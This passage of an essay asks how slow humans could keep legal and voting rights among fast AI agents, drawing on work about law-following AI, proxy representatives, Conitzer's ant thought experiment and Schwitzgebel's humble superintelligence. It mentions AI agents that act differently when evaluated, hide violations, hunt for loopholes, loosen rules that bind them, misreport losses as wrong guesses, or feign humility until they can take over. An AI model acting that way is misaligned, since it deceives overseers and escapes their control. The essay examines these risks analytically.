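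Kolt worries that people could become unable to live by law made this way. Agents might change rules before people had learnt the old ones, or write judgments that no human could follow. They might also demand the impossible. A court of fast minds that can watch for ten thousand hazards at once might think the teacher negligent for missing a loose roof tile. Kolt also thinks rules that adapted to each person from moment to moment would hardly be laws, and would instead be a form of arbitrary power.

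An agent that writes the law can also loosen the rules that bind it. Kolt gives a similar example in the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which guides how Claude models behave and credits several of them among its authors. Anthropic invited the models to help, so no deception was needed. Kolt also expects most agents to be built on a few models. The agent that drafts a law and the agent that judges it might then miss the same problems, and a check that relied on them disagreeing would fail.

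One remedy would be to make a few rules slow to change. Agents could keep following the rule on gardens until its repeal had been public for a calendar year, or until an assembly of slow people had agreed, just as Åland's parliament must agree to changes in the islands' self-government. Fast minds would accept such a long delay for very few rules, so slow people would have to choose those rules carefully.

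Strict obedience also has drawbacks. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports worries that automatic compliance would resemble perfect enforcement, which people dislike even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. Slow people would have particular reason to dislike it, because they would often miss deadlines in a fast town, and a human clerk may accept an objection that arrives an hour late. Human officials also sometimes refuse to carry out cruel laws. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that in an autocracy, agents that rigorously obeyed the law could become tools of repression.

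Much of what threatens slow people is already legal. Nobody broke the law when the teacher lost her flat. Kolt thinks billions of agents could obey the law while making small decisions that are each harmless but together do great damage. *Law-Following AI* lists a related problem for further research, which is that law-following agents would have strong incentives to look for loopholes. A slow parliament might take a year to close a loophole that the agents found in a minute.

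### A zoning change decided in a minute

The teacher would do better with an agent of her own, which could read proposals, negotiate, object and vote on her behalf. Suppose fast minds run the council of the town where she has her cottage. At ten o'clock on Monday, the council publishes a plan to allow cooling plants on her street, and it votes one minute later. The councillors consider a minute plenty of time to hear objections, but the teacher is in her garden and doesn't know about the plan or the vote.

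Her representative runs as fast as the councillors, so it has time to study the plan, consult her neighbours' representatives and bargain with the developer, but it still has to know what she wants.

Last spring she instructed her representative to oppose any new noise within 100 metres of the cottage and never to let anyone close the path to the river. These instructions are her own, and the representative can follow them without understanding why she cares. But the firm's plant would be silent and leave the path alone. It would also warm the ground enough to keep frost out of her garden, and apple trees need cold winters to fruit well. Her instructions don't cover this because she never thought to mention frost.

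The other side can also work around fixed instructions. A firm that often dealt with her representative could learn the rule about noise and put a loud plant 101 metres away. The instructions would also soon be out of date, because in the year since she wrote them, fast minds would have had a thousand years to invent things she had no reason to forbid.

The representative could guess instead. It has read the teacher's letters and knows that she gives half her apples away, and it predicts that she would accept £3,000 a year for the loss of her crop. Doctors often rely on guesses like this when a patient can't speak. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of such guesses in 2006 and found that relatives and other stand-ins correctly predicted patients' wishes about 68% of the time. A fast agent that had studied the teacher for years might do much better. But if it made about twenty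 guesses a day and was right 95% of the time, it would still be wrong about once a day.

The errors might not be random, either. If the firm's negotiator and her representative were built on the same underlying model, the firm could predict very well how little her representative would accept. There may also be no correct answer to guess, because some people form a view about losing their apple trees only when someone asks them, and perhaps only after they have had time to think.

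She could do that afterwards if the decision could still be reversed. Under such a rule, the council would vote at one minute past ten, and the teacher would have thirty days to look at the result and object. The firm could start work at once, at its own risk. This would be much less of a burden on fast minds than waiting. If reversing a plan costs the firm £1 million and this happens to one plan in a hundred, the average cost is £10,000 per plan. Waiting thirty days would have meant a delay of 82 years as the fast minds involved experience time.

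A power to undo decisions needs limits. If each of 300 villagers could cancel any plan alone, and each had a 1% chance of wanting to, about 95% of plans would fail. A more reasonable rule would let one person undo a decision about her own property, such as the £3,000 agreement, but would allow a decision about the whole street to be reopened only if enough residents asked. The new vote would have to take place at human speed.

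Within the thirty days, fast minds might have sold the site hundreds of times and borrowed against it. The law could deal with this by recording the teacher's right in the land register, so that every buyer knew the plan might be overturned. But an old orchard can't be replaced, so the firm would have to leave the trees alone until the thirty days were over. Without some such rule, the teacher would be much like the owners who lose control of capital they can't follow, since she would learn about each decision only after her opinion could no longer affect it.

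### What the ants could have asked for

All this assumes that the teacher would know what to ask for if she had time. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a case where that assumption fails. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans perfectly willing to serve them, and asks how the ants could direct them well. The humans do whatever the ants manage to ask for, so the difficulty isn't disobedience.

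Conitzer tells the story through short memoirs by the humans. In one memoir, they are allowed only to advise the ants. They can report where food is, but they can't explain an infectious fungus, and many ants die. In another, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse anyway.

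Other humans have more freedom and try to work out what the ants would want if the ants understood what humans do. A "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" decides, after some controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want here, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant.

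The teacher's arrangements have similar weaknesses. Written instructions confine her representative to things she has already thought of. If it guesses, it may end up deciding by itself what she would think if she were somebody else. A later review helps only if someone can explain to her what happened.

In another of the memoirs, humans who love killing anteaters build enormous anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies. The way slow people pay a representative could create a similar incentive. A representative that earned a fee for each bad plan it stopped would benefit when firms proposed more of them.

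However, people who merely think slowly are not in the position of ants. Conitzer's memoirs are about an enormous gap in intelligence. He treats an AI that is only faster than us as a different case, and thinks we may face it before anyone can build a superintelligence. He also considers AI that is cleverer than us but close enough that people could still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. The teacher could understand the problem with the frost in a minute. She doesn't have time to hear about everything, but a good representative could choose the few matters that deserve her attention.

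A slow person's position could get worse as the fast minds learned more. After a few calendar years, they would have had the equivalent of thousands of years to develop ideas new to her. She might still be able to understand those ideas, just as someone from the thirteenth century could probably understand a modern mortgage after an afternoon's explanation. But Conitzer doesn't see how we could be confident that humans can learn to understand everything important. If they can't, a right to review decisions would gradually lose its value as people understood fewer of them.

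### Minds that prefer to wait and ask

The fast councillors might also choose to slow down. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests designing superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and "multilateral", meaning it seeks other people's approval before it acts. He thinks this would reduce the risk of such an AI destroying humanity, an outcome Yudkowsky and Soares consider almost certain if anyone builds one.

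Schwitzgebel compares a humble superintelligence to a philosophy professor who teaches Kant. The professor knows far more than her students and could win any argument with them, but she accepts that a student might be right about a particular passage. A humble councillor could take the teacher's objection seriously in the same way, even if it could easily out-argue her. It would give her the arguments on both sides and not try to manipulate her.

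He argues for caution because many ethical theories make everyone "a decider for the world". If each mind should bring about whatever it thinks best, and one mind can act alone, a single dissenter can impose its choice even when 99% of the others disagree. This danger would be greater in a fast society, which might contain billions of minds, each with centuries to act on a mistake. A cautious council would allow one cooling plant, then see what happened and ask people what they thought before allowing another.

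How much this would help the teacher depends on whether the council measures its wait in calendar time or in time as the councillors experience it. If it waited a year as they experience it, it would be ready for the next plant in under nine hours. To be really cautious, it would have to wait for a winter and an apple harvest, which would take years of calendar time, or thousands of years for the councillors.

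Schwitzgebel finds a precedent in Edmund Burke, who responded to the French Revolution by arguing that long-standing institutions have passed the test of time and that sudden change may make things much worse. Fast minds who agreed with Burke would at first have good reason to keep human law. But within two calendar years they would have 2,000 years of their own traditions, and they might well defend those against complaints from slow people.

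Schwitzgebel's other precedent is Daoism, which he interprets as valuing the patterns of the world for their own sake and preferring to let things be. A Daoist superintelligence might view humans as a nature lover views wild animals. Some of his readers found this alarming. One thought it could slide into preserving humans as natural beauty against their will, or into managing them so subtly that they never noticed, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Being left alone is also only part of what the teacher wants, since she wants her neighbours to answer her letters as well as stay out of her garden.

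The most useful part of Schwitzgebel's proposal for slow people may be its call for many voices, if those voices are counted properly. A council that needed broad approval could consult a million copies of one fast mind before the teacher had put down her trowel. Schwitzgebel asks for human beings and AI systems of different designs to be included, which would help, but slow people would still need a fixed place in the discussion because fast minds would nearly always reply first. Restraint would also be hard to keep up if less cautious minds could build on every site that cautious ones left alone, so humility would work best alongside laws that bound everyone.

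### Who checks the agent

Any of these agents could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Kolt notes that current AI agents often recognize when they are being evaluated and then act differently, and he expects more capable agents to hide violations in ways humans can't readily detect. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the benchmarks and monitoring needed to verify that an agent actually follows the law.

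Even honest tests can leave room for many errors. If an agent passes all of 300 realistic tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. A representative that made 52,000 decisions a year could still get nearly 520 of them wrong. The results would also go out of date. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that governments could require companies to test coding agents periodically for compliance with intellectual property law and to publish the results. Under a similar rule with annual tests, a fast representative would have a thousand years of experience between tests.

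Slow people could use fast agents to check other fast agents, which Kolt thinks is possible but not safe or easy. This works badly if both agents are built on the same model. Slow people could also control the hardware that agents run on. *Law-Following AI* suggests that chips might block agents that lack a certificate. The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated and fairly easy to watch, so slow inspectors might be able to police it, at least until fast minds start designing and making their own chips.

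Some of the three kinds of agent would be harder to check than others. A forged signature breaks a rule anyone can read. Disloyalty is harder to spot, because a representative that sold the teacher's apples too cheaply could claim it had guessed wrong. Humility may be the hardest to verify, since a patient mind that planned to take over would also wait, listen and ask permission until it no longer needed to.

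The law could at least make clear whose interests a representative must serve. Participants at the workshop on law-following AI overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, which require someone such as a trustee to put another person's interests first. One suggestion was that AI systems might owe such duties to many people at once, perhaps even to the general public. That might suit an agent that works for a government, but it would be a poor rule for the teacher's representative. Her representative would have to weigh her apple trees against the town's need for cooling, which is already the council's job.

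### Whether the right is still her own

People often use their rights through others. A landlord who lives abroad has an agent collect the rent, and a British voter who can't get to the polling station can appoint a proxy. The landlord still owns his property, and the voter still has her vote. Both chose their representative, can tell it what to do and can replace it, unlike someone placed under guardianship without consent. They could also do the job themselves. The teacher lacks this last safeguard if the council votes within a minute, because she can dismiss her representative but is too slow to take its place.

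This would damage her right to vote more than her right to rent out a field. She mostly cares that she gets the rent. But a vote is supposed to express her own judgement, and if her representative predicts it from her letters, the council has counted a forecast. The forecast might be right every time, but if that were enough, the council could make its own forecasts and would not need voters.

One way to tell whether a person keeps a right that a fast agent exercises for her is to ask what would happen if she changed her mind. Suppose she has supported every cooling plant for ten years and turns against them this morning, for a reason that appears nowhere in her records. An agent that guesses her views will still vote for the next plant when it comes before the council. If she reads what the agent has done in time to withdraw the vote, the decision remains hers. If the vote is final, the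 agent has made the decision for her, even if it knows her very well.
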